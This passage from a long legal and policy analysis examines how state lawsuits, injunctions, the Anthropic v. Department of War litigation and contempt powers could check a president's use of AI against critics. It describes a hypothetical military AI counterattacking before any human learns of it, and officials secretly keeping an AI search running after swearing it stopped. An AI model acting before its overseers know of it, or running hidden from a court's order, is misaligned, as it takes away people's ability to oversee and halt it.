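| Barack Obama (eight years) | 78 | 64% |
| Donald Trump, first term | 160 | 83% |
| Joe Biden | 133 | 74% |
| Donald Trump, second term | Nearly 100 by May 2026 | About 78% |

The success rates overstate the states' success. For Trump's second term, Farnsworth and Linford count a temporary order or a partial victory as a win, and they leave out undecided cases.

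According to Bolstad's *Democratic state AGs will lead opposition to Trump in new year*, Democratic attorneys general filed 71 suits in the first year of that term. By early September 2026 the Progressive State Leaders Committee counted 136, including suits by single states, with 71 wins in 87 rulings (82%). The committee supports the plaintiffs, but its figure is close to the one in the table. *Milestone Crossed* (Goodman, 2026) reports that Just Security's tracker of suits against the administration passed 1,000 cases in November 2026. Plaintiffs of all kinds have a lower success rate, 66% of the cases with a ruling, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Policy Lawsuits Top 1,000 as Courts Block Actions in Many Cases* (2026).

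These totals don't show how many early victories lasted. A table in Ballotpedia's *State responses to federal mandates* allows a rough estimate for 34 multistate suits filed between January and early October 2025. Judges had granted an early order, or in one case a final judgment, in 20 of them (59%) and had refused an early order in two. The states dropped two more suits while waiting for the administration to release the money at issue, and ten were pending.

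Higher courts later suspended, narrowed or reversed at least seven of the 20 victories. An appeals court suspended one of the seven, a ruling against Trump's tariffs, but the Supreme Court upheld it in substance in February 2026. Another was an order to reinstate thousands of recently hired federal workers. An appeals court held 2–1 that the 19 states in that case lacked standing, according to *Appeals court suppresses state standing in federal employment cases* (2025). Ballotpedia's table still lists that order as affirmed. The table also omits suits by single states.

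States choose their courts carefully. They filed 21 of the 34 suits in Massachusetts or Rhode Island, where appeals went to a court whose active judges were then all Democratic appointees. Republican states similarly favored Texas courts under Biden. Democracy Forward (2026), a legal group that sues the administration, points out that the administration does not appeal every loss. The law professor Steve Vladeck, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump secures key appellate court wins amid lower court setbacks*, says it prefers to appeal cases with procedural weaknesses such as doubtful standing. Its success rate on appeal is therefore a poor guide to how many of the orders against it were wrong.

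NOTUS's *Democrats Are Winning in Court on One Key Issue* found that states have done particularly well in disputes over withheld federal money, where the injury is a missing payment of a known size. An AI search of fifty critics' tax and mortgage records would cost their states almost nothing, so the states' overall success rate is a poor forecast for a suit over that search.

### Soldiers and medical records

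Two groups of cases involve something closer to a power grab. In June 2025 Trump took command of thousands of California National Guard soldiers, who normally answer to the governor, and sent them to Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. California sued, and a trial judge ordered him to return control of the troops. An appeals court halted that order the same day and later said judges must defer heavily to the president's assessment.

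Trump then tried to use the Guard in Portland and Chicago. In Oregon a judge permanently blocked the deployment and, as Just Security notes, called the intrusion on the state's sovereignty an especially significant injury. On 23 December 2025 the Supreme Court refused, 6–3, to let him deploy the Guard in Illinois while the lawsuit there continued. The statute he relied on lets a president call up the Guard when he cannot execute the laws with "regular forces". The Court thought this phrase probably meant the army, so Trump would first need legal authority to execute the laws with the army. Eight days later he announced that he was withdrawing the Guard from all three cities.

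The states won, but more than six months after the first troops reached Los Angeles. They also had an unusually strong claim to standing because the president had taken soldiers whom their governors commanded. If he sent federally owned drones or robots instead, he would take nothing from the states, and they would have to rely on the weaker argument that the machines interfered with state policing.

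The second group of cases concerns data. In June 2025 the federal health department gave immigration authorities the records of millions of people on Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes. States run Medicaid jointly with the federal government and had supplied the records. Twenty of them sued, arguing that frightened patients would leave the programme and that public hospitals would have to pay for their treatment. In August Judge Vince Chhabria barred the use of those states' data for immigration enforcement, because the agencies had dropped a long-standing policy without a reasoned explanation.

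The agencies then explained their reasons. In December Chhabria let them share basic details such as addresses and immigration status, because he found that federal law allowed it, but he kept the ban on sharing health records. The states had won mainly because of procedural flaws, which the government could fix. A statute that forbade the sharing would have given the states a more lasting victory.

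States can also refuse to hand over data. Starting in 2025, the Justice Department demanded complete voter lists, including private details, and by April 2026 it had sued more than 30 states that did not comply. Farnsworth and Linford report that judges dismissed several of these suits and that one judge called the demand a "fishing expedition". But 12 states gave the department access to their full lists. A state's refusal would not have hindered the secret search, which used only federal records.

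### State laws on AI companies

A state that cannot sue the government may still be able to sue the government's AI vendor. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest AI developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Only the state attorney general can enforce these duties in court. Penalties are up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

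Neither law limits what a government may do with an AI system. SB 53 would not treat the secret search as a catastrophe, and it excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. The attorney general might have a case if a developer broke a published promise to guard against some relevant misuse, but only if the promise concerned catastrophic risk.

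Consumer-protection law could be more useful. It forbids companies to deceive their customers, so a vendor that publicly promised not to allow political surveillance and then helped with it might be liable. Attorneys general of both parties use such laws against technology companies, and *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers* (Weaver, Cease and Kromm, 2026) describes them as working across party lines on gaps in AI regulation. In 2024, Texas's Republican attorney general obtained $1.4 billion from Meta under a state privacy law for the company's use of facial recognition.

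The vendor would reply that it was doing federal work. States may not regulate the federal government directly or single out its contractors. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a state law that made it easier for certain federal contract workers to claim compensation for illness. A general ban on deception is safer from this objection because it applies to every business. An attorney general could also use it to demand the vendor's records, although claims that the records are classified could hinder this too.

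### The federal campaign against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge these laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts that the order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. The Commerce Department was due to list such laws by 11 March 2026. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) notes that the order itself named only Colorado's.

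Colorado's law required companies to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in areas such as lending and hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it on 9 April. Two weeks later the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until a judge ruled on a request for an injunction, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. On 14 May, before any ruling, the governor signed a weaker replacement, which gave the administration much of what it wanted. The litigation may not have been decisive, because Colorado legislators had already delayed the law and had other reasons to revise it.

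The order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Federal law overrides state law, a rule known as preemption, but only if it comes from Congress or from an agency using power that Congress gave it. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which its existing rules would override laws like Colorado's where they conflict. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission lacks the authority to do this.

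Congress can override state AI laws but has not done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to put one in a defence bill also failed. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The FRONTIER Act, a narrower House bill, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, which are largely the subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In November the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand, and Democrats take control of the House in January 2027.

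Most of these preemption proposals would probably leave consumer-protection law in place, because they usually exempt "generally applicable" laws. But the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* notes that experts disagree about how the phrase applies to AI. SB 53 almost certainly falls outside the exemption because it targets AI companies. A state that wants its rules for vendors to last should therefore write them into its general privacy and fraud laws.

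### Partisanship

State attorneys general mostly sue presidents of the other party. In Trump's first term, Democratic attorneys general filed 155 suits against his administration and Republicans filed four, according to Nolette's data in Cronkite News (2025). Under Biden, Republicans filed 122 and Democrats eight. Law professor Jonathan Adler, quoted by Farnsworth and Linford, complains that states now sue less to protect their own interests than to "fly the flag for their preferred team". Even Doug Peterson, who helped defeat Biden's student debt plan as Nebraska's attorney general, told Bloomberg Government that there are probably more suits against Trump than their merit justifies.

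Partisan motives do not make a suit wrong, and judges still have to find that the administration broke the law. Partisanship also helps enforcement, because whichever party holds the White House, its opponents will have the motive and the lawyers to sue. Each party can later use precedents the other has won. Iowa and other conservative states relied on *Massachusetts v. EPA*, which liberal states had won, to challenge a Biden rule on electric vehicles. The suits are cheap by government standards. By mid-October 2025, Arizona had joined some 30 cases against the administration and spent about $2 million on them.

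The system protects people unevenly, however. Court orders now often cover only the states that sued, so residents of states allied with the president may get no protection. A governor can sometimes join a suit when the attorney general won't, as the Democratic governors of Kansas and Kentucky have done in states with Republican attorneys general. But a critic whose governor and attorney general both support the president is unlikely to find a state official willing to sue over the search. A president who feared such suits could therefore focus on critics in friendly states.

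## Injunctions against the executive and how fast they come

A critic or state that can sue still needs a court order before the harm is done. Judges have issued urgent orders against the government within hours, but higher courts often suspend them.

### From emergency order to final judgment

Plaintiffs who need fast relief can ask first for a temporary restraining order, then for a preliminary injunction that lasts until the judge decides the case. If they win, the judge can make the injunction permanent. The losing side can ask for a stay, which suspends an order during an appeal. This table gives rough waits for urgent cases against the government.

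| Order | What the person asking must show | Usual wait | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order | Much the same as for a preliminary injunction, plus an immediate danger | Hours to days | 14 days, usually extendable once |
| Preliminary injunction | Likely success in the case and likely irreparable harm; the balance of hardship and the public interest must also favour it | Two weeks to a few months | Until final judgment |
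| Permanent injunction | Success in the case and an injury that money cannot repair; the same balancing applies | Several months to years | Until a court lifts it |
| Stay pending appeal | A strong case on appeal and irreparable harm without a stay; judges also weigh harm to others and the public interest | Days to weeks | Usually until the appeal ends |

Harm is irreparable if money awarded later cannot compensate for it. The plaintiffs in the Social Security case lost their injunction on this point, and the critic could lose his the same way while officials are only searching his records. Once prosecutors charge him, a judge would probably tell him to raise the illegal search as a defence in the criminal case. He may therefore have only a short time to get an injunction.

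Even an order on the first day can come too late. On 15 March 2025 lawyers sued to stop President Trump from deporting Venezuelans under a wartime law of 1798. Judge James Boasberg held a hearing that afternoon and blocked the deportations by evening, but two planes had left Texas during the hearing. More than 100 of the deported men spent four months in a prison in El Salvador. Within hours of an emergency request in April, the Supreme Court blocked further deportations from northern Texas.

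### *Trump v. CASA*

Until June 2025, a single federal trial judge could issue a universal injunction, which stops the government from applying a policy to anyone, not only to those who sued. *Trump v. CASA* concerned Trump's order denying citizenship to children born in the United States if their mothers were there illegally or temporarily and their fathers were neither citizens nor permanent residents. Three trial judges had blocked the order nationwide. The government asked the Supreme Court to narrow their injunctions, but not to decide whether the order was constitutional.

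The Court held 6–3 that universal injunctions probably exceed the power Congress has given to federal judges. Justice Barrett reasoned that a 1789 statute gave judges the kinds of remedy that English courts of equity used at the time, and that those courts made orders for the parties before them. The challengers pointed to the old bill of peace, a procedure that could settle a dispute for a whole group. Barrett replied that its modern form is the class action, which lets one person sue for many but has safeguards that universal injunctions lack.

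Judges may still give plaintiffs complete relief, even when this helps other people. Barrett's example was a neighbour who plays loud music at night. An order to turn it down protects the person who sued, but it also benefits everyone else on the street.

Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that equity had always been flexible enough to protect people outside a lawsuit. She accused the government of gamesmanship because it had avoided defending the order itself, where it was very likely to lose. Justice Jackson called the decision "an existential threat to the rule of law" because it let the executive keep violating the rights of anyone who had not yet sued.

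There is a good case for limiting universal injunctions. Challengers can pick a sympathetic court, and if several groups sue, one win is enough to block a policy for everyone, even if the government wins every other case. Judges also rule quickly, before other courts have considered the question. A 2024 count in the *Harvard Law Review* found 64 such injunctions in Trump's first term and 14 in Biden's first three years. Judges appointed by the other party's presidents issued more than 90% of the Trump-era injunctions and all of the Biden-era ones.

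The main counterargument is that the government can lose to every plaintiff and still keep doing the same thing to everyone else. It need not appeal, so the Supreme Court might never get a chance to rule. This problem is more serious in a power grab than in an ordinary policy dispute, because the victims may be afraid to sue or may not know they are victims. If the secret search covered 50 critics and one of them won in court, the aides could remove his file and keep searching the other 49.

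### What has replaced universal injunctions

*CASA* left three other ways to get broad relief, and challengers to the citizenship order soon used two of them. Thirteen days after the ruling, a judge in New Hampshire provisionally approved a nationwide class of affected children and blocked the order for all of them. Two federal appeals courts upheld nationwide injunctions won by groups of states. They reasoned that families move, so an injunction covering only those states would still leave them with the costs of children who arrived from elsewhere. The citizenship order had not taken effect when the Supreme Court agreed in December 2025 to decide whether it was constitutional.

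The third route is the Administrative Procedure Act, under which judges must "set aside" unlawful agency action. In *CASA*, the Supreme Court did not decide whether this allows a judge to cancel a rule for everyone, and trial judges have continued to do so. In September 2025, a San Francisco judge set aside the government's decision to end temporary protection for more than 300,000 Venezuelans. The Supreme Court suspended his ruling four weeks later.

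A class action would suit the fifty critics best. One of them could sue on behalf of everyone whose records the system had searched, without knowing their names, although he would first have to prove that it had searched his own. Justice Alito warned in *CASA* that judges must not approve classes so loosely that class actions have the same effect as universal injunctions. The government would probably argue that the critics' situations differed too much for a single case, but their shared claim that the whole system was illegal would be a strong answer.

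### Emergency requests to the Supreme Court

When an appeals court leaves an injunction in place, the government can ask the Supreme Court for a stay. The justices usually decide without a hearing and often without giving reasons. Steve Vladeck counted eight such requests in the 16 years of the George W. Bush and Obama administrations, 41 in Trump's first term and 19 under Biden. Trump's second administration made about 30 in 2025 alone, and won at least part of what it wanted in about four-fifths of those the Court decided that year. The government also won a stay in the voter-list case in August 2026, though the Court had earlier refused to let Trump deploy the National Guard in Illinois.

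As in the appeals courts, these figures overstate the administration's success because it chooses which losses to appeal. But the stays also affect other cases. The Court told lower judges in July 2025 that its interim orders should guide them in similar cases, even though those orders do not settle the law.

A stay can make a final ruling less useful. In July 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration dismiss nearly 1,400 Education Department employees while a challenge continued. Even if the challenge eventually succeeds, a court cannot easily rebuild the department. If an administration replaced civil servants with AI under a similar stay, the change could be just as hard to reverse.

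### *Anthropic v. Department of War*

In the most relevant recent case, the same facts went before two courts at once. Anthropic supplied its Claude AI models to the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself. The company's terms barred using them for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude, and Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

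On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced that no company doing business with the military could deal with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Challenges under the first, section 3252 of the military code, go to an ordinary trial court. Challenges under the second, a 2018 procurement law, go straight to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic sued in both courts on the same day. The dates below come from the court rulings and from Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

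| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after Anthropic sued |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Anthropic files both suits | 0 |
| 26 March | California judge grants a preliminary injunction | 17 |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit refuses a stay but speeds up the case | 30 |
| 19 May | D.C. Circuit hears argument | 71 |
| 27 August | California judge gives final ruling for Anthropic on most claims | 171 |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit rules 2–1 for the department | 200 |
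| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case | 218 |

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained the August ruling in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum written after Hegseth had announced the result. Neither side disputed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the department had it. The day after the designation, the official who wrote the memorandum told the company that they were "very close" to a new contract.

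Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a hearing beforehand. She also found that no law allowed Hegseth to make military contractors boycott Anthropic. But she rejected the company's claim that Trump's directive exceeded his powers. Her orders left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

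The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the military's needs from the start. In its *Order* (2026), the judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but saw this as mainly a financial loss to one company. They did not want to manage how the military obtained vital AI during an active conflict. They weighed these interests and refused a stay without deciding who was right about the law.

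In September Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, upheld the designation under the 2018 law. That law also covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and he held that this requires no bad motive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the department needs new versions. He also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it campaigned for AI regulation. He considered any failure to give advance notice harmless, since the company had later presented its case and lost.

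Judge Henderson thought the law was aimed at deliberate and deceptive subversion, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The different statutes explain much of the conflict between the courts, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. The statutes do not explain the disagreement over free speech, which may have arisen partly because Lin was also judging the February announcements, in which Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's politics.

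Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals court turned a defence against foreign espionage into a way to coerce suppliers.

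The March injunction protected much of Anthropic's business. The government appealed but never asked for an emergency stay, and it told the court that contractors could use Claude for work outside the department, as *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* records. But the 2018 law gave the department another way to exclude the company, and by September the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

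The California appeal was on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled, and Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

If the September ruling stands, AI companies will find it harder to refuse lawful but dangerous uses. A statute banning searches like the one aimed at the president's critics would help, because a vendor could then refuse to run such a search and still honestly offer its system for all lawful uses. The department might disagree, though, about what was lawful.

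### When the operation ends before the lawsuit begins

Rozenshtein imagines a foreign AI probing the American power grid at 3:47 a.m. An American military system detects the probe and counterattacks under authority that officials delegated in advance. Within three minutes it disrupts the other country's air defences. A human officer finds out at 3:51, the president at breakfast, and congressional leaders from the news. In the 17 days that Anthropic waited for its first injunction, such a system could complete about 8,000 three-minute operations one after another.

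The speed of an injunction matters most when the harm is hard to undo. Courts would be unlikely to halt a military counterattack however long it took, so a domestic example is a fairer test. Suppose an AI system wrongly cancels thousands of voter registrations the weekend before an election. If someone noticed in time, a judge could order officials to restore them by Monday, but a court would have far more trouble repairing the damage after the election.

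Many abuses of power take longer than 17 days. A president who uses AI to find offences by his critics still needs prosecutors to charge them and courts to try them, which takes months, so an injunction after 17 days could stop most of that. It often takes longer to find out about an abuse than to win a court ruling against it. The NSA had been collecting Americans' call records under secret court orders for seven years before the Snowden leak. The ACLU then sued and won its appeal in less than two years.

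AI systems also change while a case is pending. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes a remark at the May hearing that AI would be "totally different" within three months, and the ruling took four months. An injunction against one named model could be obsolete by the time a judge issued it. A judge would do better to forbid the conduct whichever system officials use, for example by barring them from searching citizens' records for crimes without congressional approval.

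## How courts make the executive obey their orders

An injunction against searching citizens' records would do little if executive aides kept searching them anyway. Judges have no police force of their own, so they enforce their orders mainly through contempt of court, a ruling that someone has disobeyed an order, which can lead to a fine or jail.

### From a broken order to a contempt ruling

Judges first have to find out what happened, usually after the plaintiff complains. They can demand progress reports, sworn statements and testimony. But according to Parrillo (2019), they struggle to learn why an agency has fallen short and whether it could do more. An agency that asks for more time may lack staff or may be stalling. Judges therefore often start by tightening the order, with firmer deadlines or more frequent reports. An AI search would be especially hard to check, because an official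 could swear that it had stopped while a copy of the system kept running.

If officials don't comply with a court order, the judge can hold them in civil contempt and pressure them to obey by fining them for each day of delay or jailing them until they comply. The judge can also make them compensate the plaintiff. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience with a fixed fine or jail term. It requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt that the person willfully broke the order, and a jury if the sentence could exceed six months. The president can pardon criminal contempt but not civil contempt.

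Justia's *The Contempt Power* explains that Congress confirmed both powers in 1789 and narrowed them in 1831, after a judge had abused them, but left judges free to punish disobedience to their orders.

### Who makes the arrest

The US Marshals Service jails people for contempt and makes sure fines are collected. A statute requires the marshals to carry out federal court orders, but they belong to the Justice Department, and the president can dismiss their leaders. In *The Endgame of Administrative Law*, Parrillo (2018) thought a president would very rarely stop the marshals from enforcing an order, because doing so would flagrantly break the statute and no president since the Civil War had openly defied a court order. He added that ordinary deputy marshals could challenge an unfair dismissal before the Merit Systems Protection Board, but the Board has since lost its independence from the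 president.

If the marshals refused, a judge could appoint someone else to serve court papers under Rule 4.1 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. That person's authority to arrest a federal official is much less certain, and they would have little chance of making the arrest if armed federal agents resisted.

### A prosecutor chosen by the judge

A criminal contempt case also needs a prosecutor. Under Rule 42 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, the judge starts the case by giving the accused notice of the essential facts. The judge must then ask the Justice Department to prosecute, unless the interest of justice requires another lawyer. If the department declines, the judge must appoint another lawyer.

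In *Young v. United States ex rel. Vuitton et Fils* (1987), the Supreme Court held that judges may appoint private lawyers to prosecute contempt, since courts "cannot be at the mercy of another Branch" in deciding whether to start contempt proceedings. A judge had appointed lawyers for the luggage company Louis Vuitton to prosecute people who broke an order against selling counterfeits. The Court threw out the convictions because a prosecutor should not also represent an interested party.

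Justice Scalia alone argued that judges have no power to appoint prosecutors. His view has gained support since. In 2023, Justices Gorsuch and Kavanaugh wanted the Court to hear the appeal of Steven Donziger, an environmental lawyer convicted by court-appointed prosecutors. The appeals court had upheld his conviction partly because the attorney general could supervise those prosecutors. Such supervision makes the appointments easier to defend but less useful against a president's aides.

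*Trump v. Slaughter* adds to the doubt about whether courts can appoint contempt prosecutors, because it puts lawsuits on behalf of the United States under the president's control. The best reply is that a contempt prosecutor works for the court and helps it enforce its own order. Judges punished disobedience long before independent counsels existed, so these appointments have a better chance of surviving a legal challenge than a new independent counsel law.

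### How rarely judges punished federal agencies

Parrillo's 2018 study was the first general account of contempt against federal agencies. His team read more than 650 judicial opinions that seriously considered such contempt, almost all of them written since 1945. They also found over 1,400 suits since about 1990 in which someone started contempt proceedings against an agency or official, about one a week. He counted 82 findings of contempt, some of which higher courts later overturned, and very few led to a penalty that lasted.

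| Penalty | Times judges tried it | What survived |
|---|---|---|
| Fine on an agency | 13 | Three tiny fines that nobody appealed |
| Fine on an official personally | 9 | Three, worth $2,000 to $6,500 in 2017 dollars |
| Jail for an official | 4, including credible threats | Nobody spent more than a few hours in custody |

Higher courts usually blocked penalties for reasons specific to the case, without deciding whether federal agencies are immune from fines. In 1951 the commerce secretary resisted a judgment over control of a shipping company, and an appeals court came within two days of jailing him. The Supreme Court repeatedly postponed the punishment, and the plaintiffs then settled at a large discount. In an opinion quoted by the Cato Institute, Justice Robert Jackson objected that the Court readily let judges punish ordinary people who defied them.

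Parrillo nevertheless concluded that contempt findings worked, because they shamed people. Officials, especially government lawyers, have colleagues who expect them to obey courts. Agencies often complied soon after a plaintiff asked for a contempt finding. He quotes a report that managers at the Environmental Protection Agency took the threat of contempt "quite seriously and personally, even though the threat is not real".

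His evidence cannot show how many agencies would have obeyed anyway. He also saw that shame has limits. Its force depends partly on a belief that disobedience is rare, which may be one reason judges avoid drawing attention to disobedience. He warned that members of one party might stop seeing any shame in a contempt finding against their own side.

### Broken orders in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration has put this theory to a hard test. Several organisations have counted violations, mostly in immigration cases. Balls and Strikes' *The Trump Justice Department Is Way Too Comfortable Violating Court Orders* (2026), from an outlet critical of the administration, collects their figures:

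- Federal judges in Minnesota determined in February 2026 that the government had violated at least 97 orders in 66 immigration cases in their district.
- Lawfare, a legal publication, keeps a list of immigration detention cases that does not claim to be complete. It found at least 11 deportations that broke a court order between April 2025 and April 2026.
- Politico counted more than 170 illegal deportations between January 2025 and September 2026. Its total also covers people deported without the legal process they were due, or to countries where they had protection from torture or persecution, so many of these deportations may not have broken a court order.

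The Minnesota figure is the most reliable of the three because it comes from judges, but it covers one district during an unusually large crackdown. None of the three counts shows what share of orders officials broke. Figures from New Jersey give a better indication of how often violations occur. In February 2026, the Justice Department admitted to more than 50 violations in 547 immigration cases filed there since early December, or roughly one for every ten cases. The department said the violations were unintentional.

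Some of the violations probably resulted from overwork, since the crackdown produced far more cases than government lawyers could handle. But an administration that chooses to detain people faster than it can follow court orders is still responsible for the violations that result.

Earlier administrations broke orders too. Parrillo cites rulings that Barack Obama's administration disobeyed injunctions on offshore drilling and on protecting immigrants from deportation, although an appeals court reversed the contempt finding over drilling. But judges in one state counted more broken orders in 2026 than the number of contempt rulings Parrillo found in decades of cases nationwide. The comparison is imperfect because most broken orders never lead to a contempt ruling, but it suggests that disobedience is no longer rare enough for shame to work as he described.

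### The flights to El Salvador

The longest contempt dispute concerns the Venezuelans whom the administration flew to El Salvador on 15 March 2025. At about 6:45 that evening, Judge Boasberg told the government's lawyer that any of the men already in the air had to be brought back. A department lawyer emailed this instruction to the agencies within minutes. At 7:25 the judge issued a written order barring the government from "removing" the men. It did not mention returning them. The planes stopped in Honduras and landed in El Salvador just after midnight.

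Just Security's *Chief Judge Boasberg’s Contempt of Court Inquiry Involving Blanche and Bove* (2026) describes how this happened. Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, said she had decided to hand the men over after receiving legal advice. The advice came from two senior Justice Department officials, Todd Blanche and Emil Bove, who thought the order did not cover the men because the planes had left the United States before the judge issued it in writing. The department's lawyers in the case had been telling the agencies the opposite, and one of those lawyers learned of Blanche and Bove's advice only around midnight.

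The Supreme Court ruled in April 2025 that the men had sued in the wrong court, but it agreed unanimously that the government should have given them notice and a chance to object. Officials still had to obey the order until a court lifted it, so Boasberg continued his inquiry. He found probable cause to believe that officials had committed criminal contempt, and said the government could make amends by taking custody of the men again.

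A panel of the D.C. Circuit cancelled that finding 2–1 in August 2025. According to JURIST's *DC Circuit halts contempt case over Tren de Aragua deportations*, the majority thought the order was too ambiguous for criminal contempt. The majority also objected that Boasberg had used the threat of contempt to coerce the executive after the Supreme Court had already cancelled his order. The full court declined to step in that November, but three of its judges wrote that Boasberg could still find out who had made the decision.

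Boasberg then obtained sworn statements and sought testimony from government lawyers. In April 2026 another panel, again by two to one, told him to end the inquiry. Judge Rao wrote that his order "said nothing about transferring custody". She and Judge Walker also accused him of prying into high-level deliberations on national security and diplomacy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boasberg Contempt Hearing for Noem Found on Appeal to Be ‘Abuse’*. Judge Childs dissented, saying that anyone accused of contempt could now stop a case before it began by relying on their preferred reading of an order, CFJC Today reported.

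The full D.C. Circuit agreed in June to hear the case. At a three-hour hearing on 29 September 2026, the government's lawyer, Brett Shumate, said that officials had complied with the order. He also argued that only prosecutors may investigate crimes, according to the Associated Press's *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe* (2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Weighs Limits On Boasberg's Contempt Inquiry* reports that he wanted Boasberg to refer Noem for prosecution and go no further. But a referral would go to the Justice Department, which Blanche himself was running by June.

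*Appeals court poised to allow contempt probe of DHS deportation flights* (News From The States, 2026) reported that most of the appeals court judges seemed inclined to let the contempt inquiry into the flights continue. They had not ruled by early December, more than 20 months after the flights.

The government's best argument is that nobody should go to prison for breaking an unclear order. The written order was narrower than the spoken one, and Boasberg had told the lawyers not to rush to write down his words because a written order would follow. But the written order began "As discussed in today's hearing", and he obviously meant to keep the men in American custody. If Blanche and Bove had doubts, they could have asked him. Their reading was poor, but it would be difficult to prove beyond reasonable doubt that they knew it was wrong. A judge who orders officials to stop an AI search should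 therefore list in writing everything they must do, including switching off copies and preserving the logs.

President Trump also called for the judge's impeachment, which Chief Justice Roberts publicly opposed. The Justice Department filed a misconduct complaint against the judge over his alleged comments about the administration.

### Colorado and the Bureau of Prisons

A more recent dispute moved much faster. Judge Charlotte Sweeney had ordered ICE to release Ramon Quintero Alvarez by 28 October 2026 unless it could justify keeping him. Quintero Alvarez was born in Mexico and had lived in the United States since the early 1990s. Officers let him walk out of the detention centre in Colorado and arrested him again outside. Rahman (2026) reports in *Judge blasts ICE over “ridiculous” justification for migrant arrest* that ICE official Nichole Black told the court she thought this was allowed.

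ICE had done the same to at least 18 people between 27 October and 4 November, according to MPR News' *Colorado judge finds ICE in contempt for instant re-arrests* (2026). ICE's acting director in Denver said he had copied the idea from colleagues in Minnesota, who told him that courts there had allowed it. That was partly true. Two Minnesota judges had ruled that such arrests did not violate their release orders, but two others had strongly condemned them.

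In mid-November Sweeney held Black and the government in contempt. She imposed no penalty, because the acting director had sworn that the arrests stopped after her first hearing, and she treated his promise as legally binding. ICE has released all 18 people again. This fits Parrillo's theory fairly well, since officials backed down once they had to explain themselves to a judge. But an ICE spokesperson had said the agency might still re-arrest people where the law and court orders allowed it.

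A dispute at the Bureau of Prisons suggests that some officials may feel no shame. In October 2026 a union asked a court to hold the bureau's leaders in contempt for defying an injunction that required them to restore the union's contracts. Shortly before the injunction, the bureau's director had reportedly told a meeting, "I don't take directives from the court. I take my orders from the president" (Wagner, 2026, *Union demands federal prison leaders be held in contempt*). If the report is accurate, a contempt finding might even raise his standing with the president.

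### Whether officials complied in the end

The published counts don't show how often officials eventually comply. Individual cases suggest that officials often do obey, though late, when they still have the person in custody. In January 2026 a Minnesota judge ordered the acting head of ICE to appear in person and explain why he should not be held in contempt for the agency's failure to release a man. The government released the man within hours.

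Once officials have sent someone abroad, compliance is slower and may never come. The administration brought Kilmar Abrego Garcia back from El Salvador in the summer of 2025, months after admitting it had deported him by mistake. It never brought back the men on the March flights. They left the Salvadoran prison through a prisoner exchange with Venezuela, not because of Boasberg's order.

Officials could easily comply late with an order to shut down an AI system, because they can switch it off at any time. But by then they might have passed its findings to prosecutors, who would still know them whatever a judge ordered.

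### Other ways to put pressure on officials

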